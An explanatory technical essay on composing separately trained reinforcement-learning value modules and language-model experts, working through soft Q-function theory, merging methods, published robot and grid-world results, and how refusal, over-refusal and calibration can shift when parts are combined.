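# Do safety properties survive when separately trained value modules are combined?

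## Soft Q-functions, and what it means for safety to survive

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it did), and adjusts its actions to earn more reward. Developers use it to teach robots to handle objects, and to teach language models to follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. The training is expensive, so anyone who wants two behaviours in one system would rather combine two trained parts than train a third from scratch. Composition means combining trained parts by a fixed rule, with no further training. A value module is a part that scores each possible action by the future reward expected from it, and composition combines these scores.

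A developer might combine a module that stacks blocks with one that avoids obstacles, or a language model that refuses harmful requests with one tuned for mathematics. Often only one of the parts has had safety training. Whether the combined system keeps that part's refusals, avoidance of harm and honesty depends a good deal on exactly what the developer combined, and explaining this requires some mathematics.

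### States, actions and Q-functions

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. A state is the situation an agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and a reward is the number it gets for doing it. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

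In Murphy's example, an agent moves up or down a column of cells and earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell. With a discount of 0, the agent ignores future rewards, so only the final step into the goal has a Q-value of 1 and every other move has 0. With a discount of 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward's value, so two steps from the goal, up and down both score 1 because the agent can always turn round later. At 0.9 the scores become useful. From that same cell, down is worth 0.9 and up only about 0.73, because going up first adds two steps.

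The discount also affects composition. When it is 0, the Q-function is just the immediate reward, so the Q-function of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of Q-functions. *Lever* (2026), a method for reusing trained policies, combines them this way in its zero-discount setting, with no further planning. When the discount is above 0, the sum is no longer exact. Each module's scores were computed as if that module alone would choose all later actions, which isn't true in a combined system.

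### The soft version

An ordinary agent takes the best-scored action every time. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, work instead with an agent that also earns reward for keeping its choices random. The measure of randomness is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and the temperature α sets how much the entropy is worth. The soft Q-function is then the expected future reward plus future policy entropy after an action. Three equations tie it together:

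V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summed over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(next state)

The first equation gives the soft value of a state, which is a smoothed maximum called a log-sum-exp. The second gives the best policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α) and V only makes the probabilities add up to one. The third, the soft Bellman equation, relates an action's score to the value of the state it leads to.

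Suppose a robot arm can move straight to its target or go around an obstacle, and a stacking module gives the straight path a score of 2 and the detour a score of 1. At temperature 1, the soft value is 2.31 and the arm goes straight 73% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the soft value falls to almost exactly 2, the ordinary maximum, and the arm practically always goes straight.

### Adding scores multiplies policies

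The arm now gets a second module, for avoiding the obstacle, which scores going straight at 0 and going around at 3. At temperature 1, a policy using only this module goes straight about 5% of the time. Adding the two modules' scores gives 2 for straight and 4 for around, so the combined policy goes straight 12% of the time. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescaling them to sum to one also gives 12%. The two methods always agree because exp((Q₁ + Q₂)/α) equals exp(Q₁/α) times exp(Q₂/α).

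Taking the mean of the scores instead of the sum gives 1 against 2, and the arm goes straight 27% of the time. This is equivalent to using the sum at double the temperature. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) use the mean on a real robot in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They call the result a conjunction, meaning that the robot should reach the target *and* avoid the obstacle. If we average the probabilities instead of the scores, the arm goes straight 39% of the time.

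When policies are multiplied, a module can veto an action only by giving it a probability of exactly zero. A soft policy with finite scores never does this, so a high enough score from another module can outweigh the obstacle module's. If the stacking module had scored straight at 6, the sum would be 6 against 4 and the arm would head for the obstacle 88% of the time. The obstacle module would be unchanged, and the only difference would be the larger scale of the stacking reward.

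### Policies that start from a reference model

Language models fit the same frame. In the account that Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, give, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with the token attached. Randomness for its own sake would be a poor goal here, since most random text is gibberish. Training instead penalises the model for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this round of training. The penalty's weight is β, and the best policy becomes:

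π(a | s) is proportional to π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The soft value then becomes β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/β) over the reference model's own choices, where β acts as the temperature. Suppose the reference model responds to a harmful request by beginning a refusal 20% of the time and an answer 80% of the time, and a safety module scores refusing 3 points above answering. The tuned model refuses 83% of the time when β is 1 but 40% of the time when β is 3, because a larger β keeps it closer to the reference model.

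Multiplying tuned models together counts the reference model more than once, because each tuned model already contains it. Suppose a mathematics expert is tuned from the same reference model without changing its tendency to refuse, so that it too refuses 20% of the time. The plain product of this expert and the safety expert at β = 1 refuses 56% of the time, because it counts the reference model's low refusal rate twice. The remedy is to add both experts' log-ratios to a single copy of the reference model, where a log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a tuned model's probability for a token to its reference model's. This brings refusals back to 83%. Giving each expert half weight, as a mean does, lowers them to 53%, because it halves the safety expert's contribution and the mathematics expert adds nothing toward refusal.

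Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) state the general rule in *PoEM*. It assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, and that every expert is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same β. The optimum for the new reward is then the reference model multiplied by each expert's ratio to the reference model, with each ratio raised to that expert's weight. The rule is exact for whole responses, but only approximate when applied one token at a time, as it must be in practice.

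### Three places to combine

So far we have combined the parts' scores or probabilities. We can also combine their weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network. People call all three "combining models", but they are different operations, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

Soft Q-functions score future reward, and a weighted mean of several of them approximates the optimal Q-function for the combined task. It is only an approximation because of the look-ahead problem described above. Haarnoja and colleagues say that adding Q-functions does not in general give the Q-function of the combined task, though they can bound the loss by how much the components differ.

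Methods that combine **next-token probabilities** run several language models side by side and merge their predictions at each step. They may average or multiply the probabilities, or add and subtract the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. These methods are closer to combining value functions than they look, because *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proved that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. That reward may be odd, and it may not be one that anyone intended.

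The look-ahead problem also arises in this setting. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings likely under both. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan." Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy.", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts even though what follows it is not a good joint answer. They then scored 200 endings under a prompt asking for a favourite physicist *and* author. The whole-text product correlated with those scores at 0.96, and the token-by-token product at 0.09.

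The evidence is mixed on which rule works best. Chan and colleagues found that products beat averages of probabilities on their generation tasks. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) found that, on 256 language tasks, averaging probabilities beat averaging logits, which amounts to a product. This is probably because most of their experts were weak on any given task, and in a product one weak expert can make the right word unlikely. But one would want a safety expert to be able to make a word unlikely on its own.

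**Weights.** An expert is a model fine-tuned for one task or behaviour and then used as a part. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the expert's weights minus those of the model it started from. Adding a task vector to a model, usually after scaling it, adds some of the behaviour. When they added pairs of task vectors to an image model, it kept an average of 98.9% of the separate experts' accuracy. Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

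Model merging combines models by averaging or adding their weights, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of its parts. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that merging works best when the parts started from the same model and have not moved far from it. The paper gives a bound for averaging two models: the merged model's loss exceeds the average of their losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between their weights. The loss is whatever error the developer measures, so the bound doesn't cover refusals unless the developer measured them.

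Averaging experts' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Many experts store their changes as two small matrices that the network multiplies together. If each matrix is a single number, one expert might hold 1 and 1 and another −1 and −1. Both products are 1, so the experts behave identically and their average output is 1. Averaging the stored numbers first gives 0 times 0, which is 0. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) attributes the problem to cross-terms, which multiply one expert's matrix by another's even though the two were never trained together, and reports that combining outputs consistently worked better. Lotfi and colleagues also found that averaging predictions worked better than merging.

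Distance in weights is also a poor guide to interference in behaviour. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 experts from one small model on different rewards. Although the weight changes were nearly at right angles to one another, the experts' log-ratios overlapped heavily and spanned about half as many independent directions as the rewards. A safety expert and a mathematics expert with unrelated task vectors may therefore still raise or lower the probabilities of the same words.

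### How to tell whether safety survived

A safety property survives composition if the combined system does about as well on it as the safety-trained part did alone, with the same prompts and grader. Four measures cover most of what developers mean by safety in a language model.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to count but can be misleading, because a model can engage with a harmful request without giving harmful help. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) scores each response with two classifiers, one for unsafe content and one for refusals. If a merged model's refusal rate drops, the model may have become dangerous or may have begun to answer with harmless advice, and only the score for unsafe content can distinguish the two.

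Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. The standard example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", a programming question that contains an alarming verb. If over-refusal weren't measured, a system that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. The rate should be compared with the model's rate before safety training, since few models start at zero. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the base model already refused 53% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Two safety methods that gave similar protection against attacks raised this to 66% and 99%.

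These percentages aren't comparable across papers. On prompts of the same type, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports 1.33% for its own base model, counting a response as a refusal only when its opening closely resembles a stock phrase. Both the models and the refusal detectors differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference between the models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines refusals of harmful and of benign requests into one score, which is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show which of the two changed after a merge.

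Truthfulness is the share of questions with checkable answers on which the model states what is true. The share left unanswered should be reported with it, or declining to answer would count as honesty. Calibration is how well the model's confidence matches its success rate, so 73% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 73% confidence are right. Composition can spoil calibration without changing any answers. If a module favours one of two answers with 73% confidence, adding an exact copy of it raises the confidence to 88%, even though the copy brings no new evidence and the answers are right as often as before. Averaging the two modules would keep the confidence at 73%.

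### Optimal, faithful, harmless

Much of the theory of composition is about whether the combined policy is close to the best one for the summed reward, but being close to the best is little evidence that a policy is safe. If each movement of the robot arm is a one-step task, the policy that heads for the obstacle 88% of the time is exactly optimal for the summed reward at temperature 1.

A composed model can also earn the right reward without behaving like a model trained for it. Hamidieh and colleagues compared their composed models with models trained directly on the combined reward. When the experts had been trained on fixed pairs of responses, the composed models matched the trained models' reward once the experimenters scaled up the experts' contribution. But the composed model's probabilities were closer to the trained model's than the untouched reference model's were on only 13 of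 32 combined rewards. When the experts had learned from their own fresh responses, the composed model was closer on all 32.

A combined system can do more harm than its parts did, even if it keeps their behaviour. Suppose a safety-trained model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers the rest too badly to be useful. Combined with a capable chemistry model, it might still refuse 70% but give usable instructions for the other 30%, making it less safe at the same refusal rate. Rare failures are also a concern. Hamidieh and colleagues choose the weights of their combination from a small sample of scored responses, and have not tested whether the method predicts failures too rare to appear in that sample. The sample could easily miss a refusal that fails once in ten thousand requests.

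## A robot that stacks blocks and avoids an obstacle

The stacking arm in the last section is a simplified version of a real one. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, to press one Lego block onto another. The policy received the joint angles and speeds, the gripper's position and the forces on it, and set the torque at each joint. The arm first inserted the block successfully after half an hour, and training converged within two hours. The final policy connected all four studs in each of 20 trials, and the arm recovered whenever the experimenters pushed it far off course.

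They then trained a second policy to avoid a fixed tower of Lego blocks. They rewarded it for avoiding the tower and moving toward the target block, but left out the extra reward term that makes exact insertion learnable. They averaged the two policies' soft Q-functions to produce a third policy, then ran each policy ten times with the tower in place. The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. The stacking policy hit the tower in every run but still stacked the block in three. The combined policy avoided the tower and stacked the block in all ten.

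Ten runs are too few to rule out a fairly high collision rate, since a policy that collides one time in four would complete ten runs without a collision about 6% of the time. The test also used only one obstacle, in one place. Haarnoja and colleagues counted insertions but give no collision count for the avoidance policy alone, so we can't compare it numerically with the combined policy. Both of the combined parts were also rewarded for approaching the target block, so they already had a good deal in common. That probably helped, because according to the theory, the loss from averaging depends on how much the parts disagree.

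### Pushing a cylinder in simulation

A closer comparison comes from a simulated task in which a flat arm pushes a cylinder across a table. Each policy learns to bring the cylinder to one of four lines: left (x = −1), middle (x = 0), right (x = 1) or bottom (y = −1). Averaging the bottom policy with one of the others should bring the cylinder to where their two lines cross.

Haarnoja and colleagues did this with soft Q-learning and with two older methods whose policies are deterministic, which means they always choose the same action in the same state. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network to pick the action with the highest score. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) restrict the scores to a simple curve with a single peak. The table gives the average distance from cylinder to target, first for a policy trained directly on the combined task and then for the averaged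 policy.

| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.16 |
| Bottom-middle | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.02 |
| Bottom-right | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.43 |

The averaged policy matched or beat the directly trained one in eight of nine cases and clearly failed in the ninth. I wouldn't read much into the small differences, since the spread is often about as large as the average (0.15 ± 0.14 for soft Q-learning at bottom-right).

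Soft policies suit this task because a policy rewarded only for reaching y = −1 earns the same reward at any x position, and the entropy reward makes it spread over all of them. A deterministic policy would settle on one arbitrary x position. In one example, a single-line policy never pushed the cylinder near the crossing point in 100 episodes, but the averaged policy reached that point.

Combining the modules here required a little training because the arm can choose from a continuous range of actions. The experimenters trained a network to draw actions from the averaged scores, which took almost no time and used only data they had already collected. When they ran soft Q-learning from scratch on the combined reward with the same data, it failed to converge in a reasonable time.

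### The averaged Q-function is never too low

Haarnoja and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that averaging can cause. Their proof covers two modules at temperature 1, each with the exact optimal soft Q-function for its own reward. The combined reward is the mean of the two rewards, Q_avg is the mean of the two Q-functions, and Q* is the unknown optimal soft Q-function for the combined reward.

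The proof starts from Q_avg and repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equation for the combined reward, a procedure that converges to Q* from any bounded starting point. Each step needs the soft value of the averaged scores at the next state. Since each module's policy is exp(Q − V), a line of algebra gives

log Σ exp(½Q₁ + ½Q₂) = ½(V₁ + V₂) + log Σ √(π₁π₂)

where the sums run over actions. The last sum is 1 if the two policies are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so its logarithm is zero or negative. Multiplying that logarithm by −2 gives the Rényi divergence of order ½, a measure of how far two probability distributions disagree:

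R(s) = −2 log Σ √(π₁(a | s) π₂(a | s))

The first step therefore lowers the averaged score by γ times half the expected divergence at the next state. Later steps can lower the scores further but never raise them, so Q_avg is never below Q*. The excess comes from the look-ahead problem described earlier. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) call this excess "optimism" in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* and derive the exact term that removes it.

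Lemma 1 puts a limit on the optimism:

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C*(s, a)

C*(s, a) = γ × the expected value of [½R(s′) + the largest C*(s′, a′) over actions a′]

The second line has the form of a Q-function, with disagreement in place of reward. C* is therefore the disagreement an adversary would accumulate by steering the arm toward the states where the modules disagree most.

The lemma as printed omits the ½ in front of R, but the proof in the paper's appendix includes it, as does Hunt and colleagues' formula when the two weights are equal. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018), which describes averaging as an approximate AND of two tasks, repeats the lemma without the ½. The printed version is still true, because a larger C* only weakens the claim, but it is twice as loose as necessary.

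### How much reward the combined policy loses

Lemma 1 is about scores, and a wrong score need not lead to a bad action. Theorem 1 covers the combined policy itself, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_avg). If Q_comb is the value this policy actually earns on the combined reward, then

Q_comb(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) − D*(s, a)

D*(s, a) = γ × the expected value of [C*(s′, a′) + D*(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the combined policy

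The proof follows the combined policy one step at a time. By Lemma 1, the scores the policy acts on exceed the true ones by at most C*, and the proof shows that acting on them for one step loses at most C* at that state and action. D* is the discounted sum of these losses along the path the combined policy takes. Disagreement in states the policy seldom visits therefore adds little to D*, unless it affects the worst case in C*.

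For example, with two actions, a discount of 0.9, and the same disagreement in every state, C* is 9 times the per-step divergence term, because 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and D* is 9 times C*.

| The two policies | Divergence R | C*, printed / proof | D*, printed / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.02 | 9.2 / 4.6 | 83 / 41 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.010 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

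In this example we can also calculate the exact error. The disagreement is the same everywhere, so each update removes the same amount from every score, and for the first pair Q_avg is too high by exactly 4.6. This confirms that the proof's constant is correct. But raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the policy, so the combined policy is optimal and its loss is zero. The theorem's limit on that loss is 41.

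A limit of 41 may not rule out any policy. Suppose each reward depends only on the action taken. The two rewards in the first pair then cancel, so both actions have the same average reward, and one policy can beat another only by being more random. With two actions, entropy adds at most 0.69 per step, or 6.2 over the whole future, so even the worst policy loses only 6.2, well within the limit. For the second pair, the worst policy loses 7.2 and the limit is 0.4, so the guarantee is useful.

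The discount matters as much as the disagreement, since D* grows with the square of γ/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.99, a common choice for long tasks, the limit for the second pair rises from 0.4 to about 50, even though the policies are nearly identical. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose". I think it is more useful as an explanation of why composition works when the parts mostly agree than as a number to rely on.

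### Deterministic policies

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state, every action has probability zero under at least one of them. Each product π₁π₂ is therefore zero, the logarithm of the sum is minus infinity, and the divergence is infinite. The divergence is finite only when the policies choose the same action, and it is then zero. C* and D* are infinite in any state that can lead to a disagreement, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, although DDPG did well in their pushing task.

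This is a limitation of the divergence more than of deterministic policies. At a general temperature α, the per-step term in C* is α × ½R. In the first pair, each module scores its preferred action 2.2 above the other. If those scores stay fixed while the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, the divergence rises from 1.02 to 20.6, but the per-step term rises only from 0.51 to 1.03. As the temperature approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, while the per-step term levels off at 1.10.

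A finite bound should therefore exist for ordinary agents too, and Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues prove one in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They compare the scores directly, without a divergence, and recover the earlier lemma as a special case. Their result applies to agents that always take the best-scored action and to many ways of combining rewards besides the mean. By their bound, the loss for the first pair is at most 89, which is finite but no more useful than 41.

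### Averaging shrinks the penalty for a collision

Even a tight version of Theorem 1 would not show that the arm is safe, because it compares the combined policy with the best policy for the averaged reward rather than with the avoidance module alone.

Suppose the avoidance module scores a collision 6 points below a miss. In a single decision at temperature 1, an arm controlled by this module alone collides 0.25% of the time. Averaging the module with a stacking module that scores both actions equally shrinks the gap to 3, and the arm collides 4.7% of the time, about 19 times as often. With nine such stacking modules instead of one, the gap is 0.6 and the arm collides 35% of the time. The loss is zero in each case, as it is for any one-step task.

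A developer can undo this by multiplying the penalty by the number of modules before training, or by adding the scores instead of averaging them. But either fix requires knowing how large the penalty has to be, which depends on the other modules.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions and for an agent with no entropy reward, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable. Raising the penalty further does not harm the task. The threshold depends on how long failure takes to arrive once it has become unavoidable. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away is discounted to 12% of its size. The threshold also depends on the rewards available on the way to failure, so a penalty that was large enough for the avoidance module's own task may be too small once the stacking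 reward is added.

Adding an entropy reward makes perfect safety impossible, because a soft policy gives every action some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any small probability a developer chooses, there is a penalty above which the policy takes each unsafe action no more often than that. However, the penalty has to grow with the temperature. In the paper's grid world, where an agent walks past a cliff, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. Averaging two modules affects the policy like doubling the temperature, so a penalty that was only just large enough becomes too small.

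The same work gives a reason to keep the entropy reward. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open stays away from the cliff edge, where fewer actions are safe. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, agents trained at higher temperatures withstood more random disturbance when they always took their most likely action. If the penalty is sufficient, that action is also safe. A developer could therefore train soft modules and run the combination deterministically, but the penalty would have to be sufficient after averaging. Otherwise, the most likely action could cause a collision.

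### A small loss can hide a serious harm

The combined reward is also a single number, in which stacking and avoidance can offset each other. For the second pair of policies, which nearly agree, the loss is at most 0.4. If a collision reduces the avoidance reward by 10, it reduces the average by 5. A policy's collision rate could then be about 8 percentage points higher than the optimal policy's and stay within the limit, if the collisions happen at once. If they happen 20 steps later, discounting reduces the 5 to about 0.6, and the difference could be 68 points. Any extra reward the policy earns for stacking allows still more collisions.

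Rare states make this worse. Suppose a person reaches into the workspace in one run out of a thousand, and the arm has one last decision, to stop or carry on. In such cases, the avoidance module carries on once in 10,000 times, while the stacking module stops once in 10,000. These opposing preferences are equally strong, so when they are averaged the arm carries on half the time. If the modules agree everywhere else, C* just before this state is at most 0.0035, because the expected value weights the disagreement by its probability of one in a thousand. The loss is close to zero, since averaging is exact for a final decision. But the arm strikes someone in one run out of 2,000, compared with one in ten million under the avoidance module alone. There is a 61% chance that a thousand test runs would include no such accident.

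The theorem holds in every state, so a developer who computed D* from the rare state would get a limit for that state. But the developer would have to think to check that state, and the limit would still apply only to lost reward. Any reward that averaging loses in a rare state has little effect on the expected return from the starting state. For example, a loss of 50 in a state that occurs once in a thousand runs lowers that return by at most 0.05.

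Safe reinforcement learning trains agents under explicit safety limits. One kind of limit caps the expected total cost, where a cost is a number assigned to an unsafe event. Another, called a chance constraint, caps the probability that the total cost exceeds a set amount. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a cap on the expected cost may not control rare runs with a very high cost. For example, a robot arm that brushes an obstacle at a cost of 1 in every run has the same expected cost as one that does damage at a cost of 100 in one run per hundred. Only the first arm satisfies a chance constraint that allows a cost above 10 in at most one run per thousand.

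A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may limit only the expected cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the high probability refers to the randomness of learning. With that probability, every policy chosen during training keeps its expected cost under the limit, but a single run may still exceed the limit.

Limiting an expected cost can sometimes be enough to limit the probability of a collision. If the cost is 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, the expected number of collisions is never smaller than the probability of having at least one, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, also show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of leaving the safe states,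 although the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. But this works only if collisions are counted separately, and Theorem 1 limits the loss in a sum that also contains stacking reward and entropy.

A fixed penalty isn't equivalent to a risk limit either. *Safe Value Functions* gives a small example with two actions, in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes the dangerous one a tenth of the time. An agent without an entropy reward always takes the dangerous action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, including many that exceed the risk limit.

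For small problems, the combined policy can be checked separately. Lu and Yi build a table of the probability of a violation from each state, given how much of the cost allowance is left. They use samples to estimate how the environment responds to each action, then assume the worst responses consistent with those samples. Because the samples describe the environment rather than a particular policy, the same data can certify a policy chosen later, including one made by averaging. The method requires a finite set of states and a deterministic policy, so it does not apply to the Sawyer arm, whose joint angles are continuous and whose policy chooses actions at random.

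## Where averaging fails, and the term that corrects it

The Sawyer arm's two modules had much in common. Hunt and colleagues tested when averaging soft Q-functions fails by building tasks whose modules have less in common. Their simplest environment is an 8×8 grid where the agent moves diagonally, and each combined task weights two rewards equally.

In one combined task, the first module heads left and the second heads right. No agent can do both, so the best policy resembles one of the two modules, but the averaged policy never chooses a direction and does badly. When the modules head left and up instead, an agent can do both, and the averaged policy is close to optimal even from the far corner.

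Hunt and colleagues call the hardest combined task "tricky". In the bottom-left corner, each module has a reward of 1 that the other doesn't share. In the top-right corner, both earn 0.75 from the same cells. With equal weights, the bottom left is worth 0.5 a step and the top right 0.75, so the agent should go to the top right. Neither module would go there on its own, and the averaged policy doesn't either.

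### Why the average is too high

We can work through a smaller version by hand. An agent stands in a hallway between two rooms. The split room has button A, which gives a reward of 1 in task 1 only, and button B, which gives a reward of 1 in task 2 only. The shared room has one button, which gives a reward of 0.75 in both tasks. Entering or leaving a room takes one step and gives no reward. The discount is 0.9 and the temperature is zero, so the agent always takes the highest-scoring action.

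The best policy for task 1 enters the split room and presses A forever, which scores 9 from the hallway. The best policy for task 2 does the same with B. The averaged score for entering the split room is therefore also 9, but one agent can't press both buttons at once. It earns 0.5 a step on the combined task whichever it presses.

| Score from the hallway | Split room | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
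| Average of the two modules | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| Generalised policy improvement (below) | 4.50 | 3.65 |
| True optimum for the combined task | 5.47 | 6.75 |

The averaged agent enters the split room and stays, earning 4.5 when it could have earned 6.75. Its scores are too high because they count both tasks' best returns as though one agent could collect them together. This error lowers the agent's return here because it is uneven, with the average too high by 3.53 for the split room but by only 0.54 for the shared one.

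### Generalised policy improvement

Another rule avoids the optimism by counting only what an existing policy would really earn. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) takes each part's policy, works out that policy's value on the *new* task, and gives each action the highest of these values:

Q_GPI(s, a) = the largest, over the parts i, of Q_new(s, a) when the agent follows policy i after a

Successor features make this quick to calculate. Suppose every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same measurable features, such as blocks stacked and collisions. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes a given action and then follows that policy. To get the policy's value on a new task, the developer multiplies each total by the new task's weight for that feature and adds the results. In the hallway example, the features are the two tasks'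 rewards. Entering the split room and then following the first policy gives successor features of (9, 0), so with weights of one half each, the value is 4.5.

GPI guarantees that, from every state, the combined policy earns at least as much reward on the new task as any of the parts would. An agent that takes the best-scored action once and then follows the part that gave it that score does at least as well as that part, and choosing again at every later step can't lower its return. Hunt and colleagues proved the same guarantee for soft policies, where the action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q_GPI/α) and the return includes the entropy reward.

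The scores are pessimistic, however, because they are calculated as if the agent returned to an old policy for good after one free choice. In the hallway example, both old policies would leave the shared room and return to the split one, so GPI scores the shared room at 3.65 when it is worth 6.75. The agent therefore enters the split room and earns 4.5, the same as either part would have earned. If it had started in the shared room, GPI would have kept it there pressing the button, for a total of 7.5, compared with 4.05 under the old policies.

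The grids show the same pattern. GPI did well on the left-and-right pair, where copying one part is nearly optimal. It did not consistently exploit the compatible left-and-up pair, and it failed on the tricky task.

The guarantee also allows unsafe behavior, because it covers only the summed reward. Suppose stacking a block by the direct route earns 10 but causes a collision with a penalty of 6, while the avoidance policy goes around and stacks nothing. The stacking policy then has a summed reward of 4 and the avoidance policy 0, so GPI takes the direct route and collides. Successor features list collisions separately, so a developer can see how many each old policy would cause. In this example, raising the weight on collisions from 1 to above 1.67 reverses the choice without retraining.

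### The exact correction

Hunt and colleagues' main theorem keeps the average and subtracts its error. If b is the weight on the first task's reward, the optimal soft Q-function for the combined task is

Q*(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

C(s, a) = −αγ × the expected value of log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^b π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. They call this divergence correction. The theorem requires each module to be exactly optimal for its own reward, and both to share the same environment, discount and temperature. The proof repeats the updates behind Haarnoja and colleagues' bound, but keeps the leftover term at every step instead of limiting it.

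If C were the same for every next action, the second equation would simplify, and the current correction would be the disagreement at the next state plus the correction from there on, both discounted. When C varies, the factor exp(−C/α) gives more weight to next actions with a small correction. The agent can steer toward states where the modules agree, and C measures the disagreement it can't avoid. The earlier bound used the largest correction over next actions, which is one reason it is so loose.

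At temperature zero, the recursion simplifies further. Each next action gets a total, which is the weighted average of how far it falls short of each module's best score, plus the correction for that action. C is γ times the smallest total. In the hallway example, C is 3.53 for the split room and 0.54 for the shared one. Subtracting these from the averages gives 5.47 and 6.75, so the agent enters the shared room.

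The correction removes the error in the average but doesn't change the averaged reward. At the robot arm's last decision with a person in the workspace, the correction is zero, so a perfectly corrected arm still continues half the time.

### Learning the correction

In a large environment nobody can compute C exactly, so Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The network needs the two policies and a record of how the environment responds to actions, but it doesn't need the rewards. This is useful when the modules come from different developers, since whoever combines them may not have the rewards used to train them. Successor features, by contrast, require a record of every task's reward features during training. The corrected method needs no practice on the combined task, but estimating C takes extra training, so the method is not composition in the strict sense.

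They tested it on simulated bodies with the same reward pattern as the tricky grid. Two target areas each gave a reward of 1 in only one task, and a third gave 0.75 in both. They compared it with averaging, GPI and a conditional Q-function, a network trained directly on every mixture of the two rewards. All four methods used the same experience. The paper plots the returns, mostly over five training runs, but doesn't list average scores, so the table gives outcomes instead.

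| Body | Averaging | GPI | Conditional Q | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | Poor | Misses the shared target | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Arm with five joints | Mostly goes to a single-task target | Mostly goes to a single-task target | Reaches toward the shared target | Reaches toward it, with the best returns |
| Jumping ball | Poor | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds |
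| Four-legged "ant" | Poor | Almost always reaches it | Poor | Almost always reaches it |

In another test, the ant had two goals in different places and no shared target. The averaged policy often stopped between the two, where it earned nothing. GPI and the corrected average did equally well, and the conditional Q-function did slightly worse.

GPI's results depended noticeably on the temperature, which also affected the whole comparison. When it was too low, the policies often learned only one way to do a task and all the methods behaved alike. When it was too high, the policies were too random to do well.

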